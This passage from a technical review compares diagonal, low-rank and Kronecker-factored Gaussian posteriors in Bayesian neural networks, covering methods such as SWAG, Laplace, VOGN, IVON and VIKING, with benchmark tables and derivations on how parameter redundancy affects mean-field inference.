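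## Diagonal against low-rank and Kronecker-factored covariances in large networks

To find out whether correlations between weights matter in networks with millions of weights, researchers have to compare approximations with one another on held-out data. Methods with different covariances usually also differ in their optimiser, temperature or tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference in results is due to the covariance. The clearest evidence comes from studies that derive both covariances from the same trained network.

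### Two covariances from one run of training

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the path that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes through weight space. This path is noisy because SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples. SWAG starts from a trained network and continues SGD at a high, constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving among good solutions. It records the weights $T$ times and uses their average, $\bar\theta$, as the mean of the Gaussian. The single network with these average weights is called SWA, for stochastic weight averaging.

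The diagonal version, SWAG-Diag, gives each weight the variance it had along the path. The full version also stores the last $K = 20$ deviations from the running average as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$, and adds them as a low-rank term:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \theta_t^2 - \bar\theta^2\Big), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{SWAG}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \frac{\hat D \hat D^{\mathsf T}}{K-1}\Big)$$

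Each term in the second formula contains roughly the whole variance of every weight, which is why the formula has a factor of one half. The two versions therefore have the same mean and about the same variance for each weight and differ mainly in whether the weights are correlated.

Even so, SWAG and SWAG-Diag distribute their variance very differently. With a million weights, SWAG has about half of its total variance in 20 directions, or about a fortieth of the total in each. SWAG-Diag spreads the same total over a million directions, so a typical one gets 25,000 times less. Maddox and colleagues found that in a 164-layer network, SWAG-Diag had almost no variance along SWAG's main directions. They also found that SWAG had more variance in directions where the posterior was wider, so its low-rank term seems to follow part of the posterior's shape.

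Neither version is variational inference, because SGD does not minimise a divergence from the posterior. The learning rate also affects the Gaussian's width. SWAG-Diag keeps each weight's full variance, whereas mean-field variational inference would shrink it. In the earlier two-weight regression, that shrinking removed most of the excess variance in the direction the data constrain. A poor result for SWAG-Diag is therefore only indirect evidence against mean-field variational inference.

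### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

ImageNet is a dataset of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Maddox and colleagues ran SGD for ten more epochs on two networks already trained on it, then averaged the predictions of 30 weight samples.

| Method | DenseNet-161 accuracy | NLL | ECE | ResNet-152 accuracy | NLL | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWA | 78.60% | 0.866 | 0.051 | 78.92% | 0.868 | 0.061 |
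| SWAG-Diag | 78.59% | 0.856 | 0.046 | 78.96% | 0.858 | 0.057 |
| SWAG | 78.59% | 0.830 | 0.020 | 79.08% | 0.821 | 0.028 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 78.60% | 0.836 | 0.019 | 78.92% | 0.823 | 0.018 |

Farquhar and colleagues cite these results as evidence that covariance matters less in large models, and describe the diagonal version's NLL and ECE as "marginally worse". That is fair for the NLL, but the low-rank covariance roughly halves the ECE in both networks. The diagonal version also captures only 27 per cent of the NLL improvement from SWA to SWAG in DenseNet-161, and 21 per cent in ResNet-152. Farquhar and colleagues add that the diagonal version is slightly more accurate, but this relies on an accuracy of 80.0 per cent for ResNet-152, where Maddox and colleagues report 78.96.

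However, the last row shows that calibration this good does not require a covariance. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number, chosen on held-out data, and leaves the weights unchanged. On ImageNet it matched or beat SWAG's ECE. It did much less well when the test data differed from the training data, barely improving on SWA for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, a dataset with similar classes but different images.

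| ECE on STL-10 | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG-Diag | SWAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.172 | 0.146 |
| PreResNet-164 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.131 | 0.111 |
| WideResNet-28x10 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.102 |

The low-rank covariance had the lowest ECE and NLL in all three networks. This is better evidence for modelling correlations than the ImageNet result, since rescaling the logits could not produce the same improvement. Still, every method was badly miscalibrated on these images, with confidence and accuracy differing by at least ten percentage points.

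On test images from the training distribution, the results were less consistent. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Dataset and network | NLL, SWAG-Diag | NLL, SWAG | ECE, SWAG-Diag | ECE, SWAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.220 | 0.202 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
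| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.016 | 0.948 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.684 | 0.660 | 0.024 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

SWAG had lower NLL than its diagonal version in five of six cases and lower ECE in four. But on CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 had more than twice the ECE with the low-rank covariance as with the diagonal one. The largest and most consistent gains were in VGG-16, which was the worst calibrated network when no covariance was used.

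Farquhar and colleagues tested both versions themselves on CIFAR-100 with PreResNets of several depths and saw no difference in NLL or accuracy. They took this as a sign that these networks have solutions where a diagonal Gaussian fits well, but warned that SWAG's samples "cannot carry too much weight". Their result is compatible with the table, where the NLL gap for PreResNet-164 is 0.024 and the diagonal version's standard deviation between runs is 0.019. All their networks had more than two hidden layers, so the test doesn't show whether correlations matter more in shallower ones.

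In a separate test of unfamiliar inputs, Maddox and colleagues trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used a symmetrised KL divergence to measure how far apart its uncertainty was on the known and unknown classes. SWAG scored 3.31, SWAG-Diag 2.27 and an ordinary network 3.14. Including correlations between weights therefore raised the score well above the diagonal Gaussian's, but only slightly above that of a network with no weight uncertainty.

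### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored Laplace approximations

The Laplace approximation also allows a comparison of covariance structures from one trained network. The diagonal version normally keeps only the diagonal of the precision matrix $\Lambda$, estimated from the curvature at the solution, and gives each weight the mean-field variance $1/\Lambda_{ii}$. Diagonal Laplace therefore approximates variational mean-field more closely than SWAG-Diag does.

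The Kronecker-factored version, known as K-FAC, uses the fact that the gradient of a layer's weights is a product of the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ at its outputs. As *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, K-FAC represents the curvature of each layer by a covariance matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs:

$$\Lambda \approx N\, \mathbb{E}[a a^{\mathsf T}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[g g^{\mathsf T}] + \text{prior precision}$$

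Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, compared the two versions in language models. They built on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrix $W^0$ and trains a small correction, the adapter. Their adapter has the form

$$W = W^0 + A R B$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that they computed in advance, and only the small square matrix $R$ in the middle is uncertain. In the main version, $A$ and $B$ come from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of $W^0$, which picks out its strongest directions. The table shows their results for LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

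| Questions and size of $R$ | ECE, diagonal | ECE, Kronecker | NLL, diagonal | NLL, Kronecker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy, 32 by 32 | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
| ARC-Easy, 64 by 64 | 0.133 | 0.074 | 0.572 | 0.531 |
| OpenBookQA, 32 by 32 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| OpenBookQA, 64 by 64 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.652 | 0.652 |

A second version of the SVD, which takes the training inputs into account, gave similar results. Across both versions, the Kronecker covariance had the lower ECE in seven of eight comparisons, at almost the same accuracy. When $A$ and $B$ were built from random vectors or fixed cosine waves, the models were much less accurate, and the diagonal covariance had the lower ECE in seven of eight comparisons.

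One explanation is that the Kronecker posterior was simply wider. More variance would help an overconfident model and hurt an underconfident one. Dubovik and colleagues chose the prior precision after training by maximising an estimate of the evidence. If they did this separately for each covariance, the two posteriors could differ in overall width as well as in correlations. They also computed the two with different software.

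On RoBERTa-large, a smaller language model, the differences in ECE were below 0.02. The diagonal version did slightly better on the CoLA dataset, and the Kronecker version usually did better on the RTE dataset.

A diagonal covariance over $R$ still produces correlated weights in the original model. With $A$ and $B$ fixed, this adapter has the same structure as the three-matrix product that Farquhar and colleagues used to reproduce a Kronecker-factored Gaussian. Even so, replacing the diagonal covariance over $R$ with a Kronecker covariance reduced the ECE on ARC-Easy by around 40 per cent.

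Comparisons of covariances can mislead when the trained networks differ. Maddox and colleagues tested Kronecker-factored Laplace on their six combinations of CIFAR dataset and network, and SWAG-Diag had the lower NLL every time. The likely reason is that SWAG-Diag is centred on averaged weights, which were more accurate than the single SGD solutions used for Laplace. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, for instance, the accuracies were 74.7 and 72.4 per cent.

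### Learning the covariance during training

SWAG and Laplace add a covariance to weights that ordinary training has already found. Variational inference optimises the mean and covariance together, so it can favour regions where a diagonal covariance fits well, as Hinton and van Camp expected.

Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, trained large diagonal posteriors with a method called Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN). At each step it draws weights from the current Gaussian and computes the gradient $g_i$ for every example in the batch. Without momentum and at a temperature of 1, the updates are

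$$s \leftarrow (1-\beta)s + \beta\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i^2, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\, \frac{\hat g + \tilde\delta \mu}{s + \tilde\delta}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N(s + \tilde\delta)}$$

Here $\hat g$ is the average gradient, $M$ the batch size, $N$ the number of training examples and $\tilde\delta$ the strength of the prior. The squared gradients approximate the curvature for each weight, so $N(s + \tilde\delta)$ serves as $\Lambda_{ii}$. The method therefore updates the mean-field variance $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ as the mean changes. Noisy K-FAC, an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, uses the two Kronecker factors in place of $s$ and samples correlated weights.

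With an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the diagonal method did better on every measure.

| Method | Covariance | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOGN | diagonal | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| Noisy K-FAC | Kronecker-factored | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this can be reconciled with the SWAG results because VOGN, unlike SWAG, searches for solutions that suit a diagonal covariance. That would support Hinton and van Camp's argument, but the comparison is too loose to establish it. Osawa and colleagues, who developed the techniques that made VOGN work at this scale, write that they did not compare it extensively with Noisy K-FAC because that method takes a long time to tune.

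The width of VOGN's Gaussian also depends on settings unrelated to correlations. Osawa and colleagues counted each ImageNet image five times to allow for data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. This has the same effect on the objective as a likelihood temperature of 0.2. Their algorithm also adds a damping constant to the precision, which narrows the Gaussian further. Temperature scaling alone changed the ECE of DenseNet-161 by 0.03, so differences in width could account for much of the 0.05 gap between VOGN and Noisy K-FAC.

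VOGN needs less computation than methods with more elaborate covariances, but it is slower than SGD or Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. On ImageNet, it took 76 seconds per epoch, compared with 44 for either optimiser. VOGN spends the extra time computing a separate gradient for each example.

SLANG, introduced by Mishkin and colleagues, is closer to SWAG in the correlations it models. During training, it uses gradients to learn a precision matrix with a diagonal and a low-rank part. It estimated uncertainty more accurately than mean-field methods on small regression and classification benchmarks. These gains do not contradict Farquhar and colleagues' claim about large networks, because the benchmarks used small networks, where they also expect correlations to matter.

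### Fewer variances than mean-field

In *The k-tied Normal Distribution*, Swiatkowski, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that restricting the mean-field family even more often does not make it worse. One might expect it to if correlations were the main thing missing from mean-field. They arranged the standard deviations of a layer's weights in a matrix with the same shape as the weight matrix. After ordinary mean-field training, a rank-2 matrix reproduced the matrix of standard deviations almost completely.

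They then built this pattern into the approximation. The weights remain independent, but their standard deviations come from two thin matrices:

$$\sigma_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} u_{il}\, v_{jl}$$

For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, $k = 2$ needs 400 numbers for the standard deviations instead of 10,000. Replacing the standard deviations after training with a matrix of rank 2 or more caused little loss in predictive performance in a fully connected network, a small convolutional network, a recurrent network and an 18-layer ResNet. For the ResNet, Swiatkowski and colleagues also found no loss in measures of uncertainty, including ECE. Training the other three networks with the tied form from the start worked about as well as ordinary mean-field. It also reduced the noise in the gradients relative to their size, which sometimes sped up training.

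The experiment shows that these networks do not need a freely chosen variance for every weight. It does not test whether correlations between weights matter, because both approximations leave them out. Over-pruning may also explain part of the pattern, because each unused unit gives a whole row or column of the matrix similar values.

The result does remove one possible objection to Kronecker-factored Gaussians, which is that their variances must be products of an input term and an output term. The tied form has the same restriction when $k = 1$, and a matrix with that restriction explained most of the variation in the standard deviations.

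### IVON and training at larger scale

The strongest results for diagonal posteriors come from an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, developed it to avoid VOGN's separate gradient for each example. IVON estimates the curvature from the same average gradient that an ordinary optimiser uses. It draws weights $\theta$ from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variances $\sigma^2$, computes the gradient $\hat g$ there, and uses

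$$\hat h = \hat g\, \frac{\theta - m}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \alpha\, \frac{g + \delta m}{h + \delta}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda(h + \delta)}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are running averages of $\hat g$ and $\hat h$, $\delta$ is the strength of the prior and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples. To see why $\hat h$ estimates curvature, suppose that the gradient changes by $h(\theta - m)$ as a weight moves away from its mean. Multiplying by $(\theta - m)$ and averaging gives $h\sigma^2$, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ leaves $h$. The effects of other weights average out because the draws are independent. A small extra term in the update of $h$ keeps the variances positive.

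Shen and colleagues trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture on about 49 billion tokens. The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per token) of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a standard version of Adam. IVON also improved perplexity on the two smaller models, by 0.2 and 0.4. A 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet gave the following results.

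| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

About two-thirds of IVON's improvement in NLL over SGD comes from the mean weights alone, so IVON scores better partly because it trains a better network. Most of the improvement in ECE comes from averaging over the posterior. On CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet, however, the mean weights had a higher NLL than SGD (1.284 against 1.083), and averaging reduced it to 0.912.

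A smaller experiment compares several Bayesian methods on one network, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Bayes by Backprop is the usual mean-field method.

| Method | Covariance | NLL | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | none | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | diagonal | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| VOGN | diagonal | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | diagonal | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | low-rank plus diagonal | 0.230 | 0.024 |
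| Ensemble of five SGD networks | none | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Mixture of five IVON posteriors | diagonal for each | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON and Bayes by Backprop use the same family of distributions, but their NLLs differ by 0.070. On CIFAR-10, adding correlations to SWAG-Diag never improved the NLL by more than 0.018. Poor results from a mean-field network are therefore weak evidence that independence is the problem, unless the training method is good. IVON, VOGN and SWAG were about equally good at distinguishing unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images.

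An earlier version of IVON also won both tracks of a NeurIPS 2021 competition that scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of an HMC reference. This tests the approximation more directly than accuracy or ECE does. However, the winning entry was a mixture of separately trained diagonal Gaussians, so it could cover several regions of the posterior. Winning also shows only that it was closer to the reference than the other entries, and none of those had a fully correlated posterior trained at the scale of VIKING, a later method whose developers compare it with IVON.

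IVON's calibration depends strongly on the starting value of $h$. On CIFAR-10 the ECE was 0.039 when $h$ started at 0.1, 0.007 at 0.5 and 0.033 at 5. At 0.001 the network did not learn, and its accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent. Shen and colleagues tuned the starting value on the 20-layer ResNet and kept it for the other CIFAR networks, which still had low ECEs, so the good results do not require tuning for every model.

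The starting value matters because $h$ changes very slowly. Each step keeps 99.999 per cent of the old value, and training took 200,000 steps, so about 13.5 per cent of the initial 0.5 remained at the end. With 50,000 training images, this remainder alone limits the standard deviation of a weight with no estimated curvature to about 0.017. At the optimum of the ELBO, such a weight would return to its prior standard deviation, which is 0.32 with these settings. IVON may thus work well partly because training ends before it reaches that optimum, which avoids the excess variance that wide mean-field networks can have.

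IVON's computing requirements can fairly be called "nearly identical" to Adam's for small networks, but IVON took 23 per cent longer than Adam to train GPT-2 with 125 million weights and 19 per cent longer with 355 million. Predicting with the posterior takes more computation than using the mean weights, since averaging 64 samples needs 64 passes through the network. In the GPT-2 experiments, averaging improved on the mean weights only with more than eight samples.

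### Posteriors over adapters in language models

Putting a distribution on every weight of a large language model takes a lot of computation, so recent work mostly puts one on the adapter weights instead. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) contrasts two earlier methods. Laplace-LoRA trains the adapter as usual and then adds a Kronecker-factored Gaussian, while BLoB learns a diagonal Gaussian during training with Bayes by Backprop. According to the paper, neither gives large gains in accuracy, and both have to trade accuracy against calibration. The two methods differ in both covariance and training, so comparing their scores cannot show which difference matters.

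An ordinary LoRA adapter is a product $BA$ of two thin trained matrices. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) derives that the entries of $BA$ are uncorrelated when the entries of $B$ and $A$ are independent, and presents a Kronecker alternative. The derivation is correct only if the entries of $B$ and $A$ have mean zero. Otherwise, entries in the same row or column of $BA$ can be correlated, as in the earlier product of two mean-field layers. Training generally moves the means away from zero, so even a diagonal posterior over an adapter correlates some weights of the full model.

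Dubovik and colleagues tested how many correlations an adapter needs by varying the number of low-rank directions in SWAG. For ordinary LoRA matrices of rank 8 on CoLA, reducing the directions from ten to two raised the ECE from 0.037 to 0.078. When they put the distribution on the small matrix $R$ instead, two to five directions were enough, and performance fell clearly only when they removed every off-diagonal term. Choosing coordinates that suit the model seems to reduce the need for correlations without eliminating it. Their covariance formula includes SWAG's factor of one half, so removing the low-rank term would also halve each variance unless they corrected for it.

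The choice of inference method sometimes mattered more than the choice of covariance. SWAG and Kronecker-factored Laplace both allow correlations, and Dubovik and colleagues consider them about equally expressive, but their calibration differed in LLaMA2-7B with $R$ of size 64 by 64. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, SWAG had an ECE of 0.205 and Laplace had 0.079. On ARC-Easy, SWAG had the lower ECE, at 0.051 compared with 0.085 for Laplace.

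*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) trains a correlated posterior in models of up to 14 billion weights, or 30 billion in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It combines Kronecker factors with a flow, a learned invertible function that can make the distribution non-Gaussian. The paper reports better NLL at competitive accuracy, with the largest gains in ECE when the test data differ from the training data. When the two differ only slightly, methods that add uncertainty after training remain effective. SWAG's low-rank covariance also helped on shifted data, when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on STL-10. However, *Bayesian-LoRA* changes the training objective and the shape of the distribution as well as the covariance, so its gains may not come from correlations.

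## Redundant parameters and fully correlated posteriors

Deep networks are usually overparameterised. They have more weights than the data can determine, so many weight settings give the same function. In the linear models described earlier, mean-field inference did worst near the data when there were many weights and the data spanned few directions. This suggests that correlations between weights matter more as networks grow, but Farquhar and colleagues argue the opposite.

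### A ReLU network with two weights

The simplest redundant network has one hidden unit and two weights. If we multiply one weight by a positive number $\gamma$ and divide the other by it, the function stays the same:

$$f(x) = w_1 \max(0, w_2 x) = \frac{w_1}{\gamma} \max(0, \gamma w_2 x)$$

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) use this example in *VIKING* to explain why mean-field inference struggles in large networks, and they credit it to Dinh and colleagues. They allow any non-zero $\gamma$, but a negative $\gamma$ would activate the unit for the wrong inputs.

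Suppose there are 100 observations at $x = 1$, with an average output of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The observations fix the product $w_1 w_2$ near 1 but not the individual weights, because the likelihood is constant along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$. Kobialka and colleagues point out that a Gaussian prior favours the point on this curve where the two weights are equally large. With a prior variance of 1, the weights can still vary considerably, and about two-thirds of the exact posterior has $w_2$ between 0.65 and 1.5.

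The table compares the exact posterior with the Gaussians that have the highest ELBO. The middle column gives the variance in the direction of the curve at $(1, 1)$.

| Distribution | Variance along the curve | Predictive variance at $x = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| Best full-covariance Gaussian | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Best mean-field Gaussian | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Variance across the curve harms the predictions. Too little variance along it does no harm by itself, because every point on the curve gives the same function. An independent Gaussian is equally wide in both directions here, and this compromise makes the predictive variance twice as large as it should be. Allowing a correlation removes about 60 per cent of the excess, but it cannot remove all of it because a Gaussian cannot follow the bend in the curve.

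Every hidden ReLU unit in a deep network can be rescaled in the same way. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units each has 300 of these units but more than 20,000 weights, so rescaling accounts for only a small part of the redundancy.

### Splitting one neuron into several

Another kind of redundancy appears when a network has more hidden units than the function needs. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, works out the posterior for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let the vector $\omega^*$ hold the incoming and outgoing weights of one necessary unit. Several units can replace it if unit $m$ has weights

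$$\omega_m = \sqrt{c_m}\; \omega^*, \qquad c_m \ge 0, \qquad \sum_m c_m = 1$$

Multiplying both the incoming and the outgoing weights by $\sqrt{c_m}$ multiplies the unit's output by $c_m$, so the copies add up to the original. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so, unlike with rescaling, a Gaussian prior does not favour one split over another. Even unlimited data would leave the shares $c_m$ uncertain.

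The shares can vary without changing the predictions, and this variation makes the weights strongly correlated. For a fixed assignment of copies to original units, the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With five inputs and two copies, each weight in one copy has a correlation of −0.97 with the corresponding weight in the other. Within a copy, all the weights grow and shrink together.

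Rügamer checked the theory by sampling posteriors for networks of up to 40 units, using data from a five-unit network. The sampled shares closely matched the predicted distribution. In networks with five units, where the units can only swap places, the total variance of the weights stayed constant as the data increased, while the predictions converged to the true function. The remaining uncertainty about the weights matters for uses that depend on them, such as continual learning, where it distorted estimates of which weights were important.

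Strong posterior correlations therefore do not prove that a mean-field Gaussian must predict badly. It could use small variances to cover one of the equivalent splits and leave out the rest, but the ELBO may penalize this solution.

### The penalty for redundant weights

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, measure this effect by comparing two approximations with the same adjustable means and variances. One is an ordinary mean-field Gaussian, $q_0$. The other, $q_{\text{mix}}$, starts from the same independent Gaussian approximation to the likelihood, averages it over all the transformations that leave the true likelihood unchanged, and then multiplies it by the prior. Under two conditions both have the same expected log-likelihood, and their ELBOs differ by

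$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q_{\text{mix}}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q_{\text{mix}})$$

They call this difference the invariance gap. They prove that the conditions hold for swapping hidden units and for translations, which shift the weights in directions the data do not constrain. They do not prove it for rescaling, which changes the density of a Gaussian prior.

For a layer of 50 hidden units whose $50!$ arrangements are well separated, the gap is $\ln 50!$, or about 148 nats. It falls to zero if $q_0$ returns to the prior, because all the arrangements then coincide. The ordinary ELBO therefore penalises a mean-field network for fitting the data in one particular arrangement.

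Kurle and colleagues calculate the gap exactly for a linear model with $K$ weights in which every input is 1:

$$y = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k + \epsilon$$

The data determine only the sum of the weights. Each weight has a prior variance of $K$, so the prior predictive variance is 1 for any number of weights. With $N$ observations and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the predictive variances are

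$$V_{\text{exact}} = \Big(\frac{N}{\sigma^2} + 1\Big)^{-1}, \qquad V_{\text{mean-field}} = \Big(\frac{N}{K\sigma^2} + 1\Big)^{-1}$$

With $K$ weights, mean-field is as uncertain as exact inference would be with only $N/K$ observations. In their example, with ten observations and a noise variance of 0.059, the exact predictive variance is 0.006 for any $K$, while mean-field gives 0.055 with ten weights and 0.85 with 1,000. Odgers and colleagues found the same excess variance near the data in linear regression.

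A mean-field Gaussian with smaller variances would give exactly the right predictions at these inputs, but every redundant weight would add about 2.1 nats to its divergence from the prior. Fitting the ten observations perfectly gains at most 171 nats over the prior, so with more than about 83 weights this solution has a lower ELBO than ignoring the data. The mean-field family therefore contains a good approximation for these inputs, but maximizing the ELBO does not select it, which is a failure of Foong and colleagues' second criterion. However, this Gaussian would be far too confident in directions without data.

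In the solution Kurle and colleagues print for the ordinary ELBO, the predicted mean also returns to the prior as $K$ grows. This seems to be a mistake, because the best diagonal approximation to a Gaussian always has the correct mean. Their linear model therefore explains the excess variance of wide mean-field networks but not the loss of the predicted mean, which *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* proves for one hidden layer.

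Changing a unit's incoming weights in a direction perpendicular to all the activations it receives on the training data does not change the network's outputs on that data. Such directions always exist if the layer feeding the unit has more units than there are training examples. Kurle and colleagues describe these translations for one example at a time and have no efficient way to compute the gap for a whole network. They see no contradiction with Farquhar and colleagues' existence theorem, which is not about what inference finds.

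### Whether redundancy can help mean-field

Redundancy might also help mean-field inference. If many weight settings give the same function, variational inference can settle on any of them, and the weights may be nearly independent at some. This would extend Hinton and van Camp's argument that learning favours such regions.

Whether redundant parameters help mean-field inference depends on the kind of redundancy. Rescaling does not help, because multiplying individual weights by constants does not change the correlations that the likelihood creates between them. Swapping hidden units does not help either, because it only relabels the same correlations. Rotating the units of a linear layer can help, as it did in the earlier two-weight regression.

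Splitting also helps because one copy can carry the whole contribution while the others switch off, and a unit with an outgoing weight near zero can have independent incoming weights. Over-pruning produces this arrangement, but it can also switch off useful units.

The HMC samples described earlier suggest that the posteriors of deep networks have regions where the parameters are nearly independent, but the samples do not show that training reaches such a region that also predicts well.

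### How VIKING correlates every weight

Fadel and colleagues' method, VIKING, aligns a Gaussian with the redundancy around the current solution $\hat\theta$ instead of relying on training to find such a region.

It first finds the directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss. Let $J$ be a matrix with one row per training example, containing the gradient of that example's log-likelihood with respect to all the weights. A small change $u$ with $Ju = 0$ leaves the loss on every example the same, to first order. These directions form the kernel, and the directions perpendicular to them form the image. The matrix

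$$P = I - J^{\mathsf T}(JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}J$$

projects any vector onto the kernel. VIKING then gives each of the two subspaces a single variance:

$$\Sigma = \sigma_{\text{ker}}^2\, P + \sigma_{\text{im}}^2\, (I - P)$$

To draw a network from this distribution, the algorithm takes a vector $\epsilon$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, splits it into its two projections and scales each one:

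$$\theta = \hat\theta + \sigma_{\text{ker}}\, P\epsilon + \sigma_{\text{im}}\, (I - P)\epsilon$$

The log-likelihood of the sampled network estimates the first term of the ELBO. The divergence from the prior has a closed form that depends only on the two variances, the length of $\hat\theta$ and the dimension of the kernel. The quantity $\epsilon^{\mathsf T}P\epsilon$ estimates this dimension. Gradient steps then update $\hat\theta$ and the two variances. The projection $P$ has no parameters of its own because the data and the current weights determine it.

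In the two-weight network, the kernel is the direction along the curve at the solution, and the image is the direction across it. VIKING with $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2 = 0.09$ and $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2 = 0.005$ is the best full-covariance Gaussian in the table above. A mean-field Gaussian also has two variances there but does worse because of its orientation, not its number of parameters. In a network with a million weights, VIKING can correlate every pair of weights using two variances, whereas mean-field uses a million variances and has no correlations.

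Kobialka and colleagues show that a Laplace approximation keeps the prior variance in directions that the data do not constrain, so the prior variance is a natural value for the kernel variance $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$. Fadel and colleagues set the two equal and learn a single value for both.

The main difficulty is computing the projection, because $P$ has as many rows and columns as there are weights. VIKING solves the equations iteratively with conjugate gradients, without storing $P$, and processes the training data in small batches. The kernel changes at every step because $\hat\theta$ does, so the algorithm mixes the previous projected vector with fresh noise each time and projects the result using only the current batch. On Fashion-MNIST, reusing the old vector without fresh noise gave the highest training accuracy but poorer test results.

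Because of this shortcut, a sample drawn during training may change the loss on examples outside the current batch. The projection also preserves only the loss, so in classification, a move within the kernel can still shift probability from one wrong class to another.

### VIKING against IVON

Fadel and colleagues compared VIKING with IVON, the diagonal method that had given the strongest results in large networks. They used a convolutional network with about 44,000 weights for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet with about 272,000 weights for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives averages over three runs.

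| Dataset | Accuracy, VIKING | Accuracy, IVON | NLL, VIKING | NLL, IVON | ECE, VIKING | ECE, IVON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.077 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.0% | 89.7% | 0.332 | 0.335 | 0.075 | 0.073 |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 94.3% | 0.177 | 0.302 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 83.5% | 0.407 | 0.817 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| ImageNette | 88.7% | 87.6% | 0.403 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.069 |

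VIKING and IVON performed similarly on the two simplest datasets, with IVON having the better NLL on MNIST. VIKING did much better on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Fadel and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet being more overparameterised, which is consistent with the network sizes. The ResNet has several weights for every training image, while the smaller network has fewer weights than MNIST has images. On ImageNette, where the network is the most overparameterised, VIKING had the better NLL but IVON had the better ECE, though the ECE difference was smaller than the variation between IVON's runs.

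However, IVON performed unusually badly in this comparison. Its NLL on CIFAR-10 was worse than the 0.536 of an ordinary network in the same table. Shen and colleagues' 20-layer ResNet, with the same block layout, had an NLL of 0.219 with IVON and 0.288 with SGD. Both are much better than VIKING's 0.407, though differences in data augmentation and training length may explain part of the gap.

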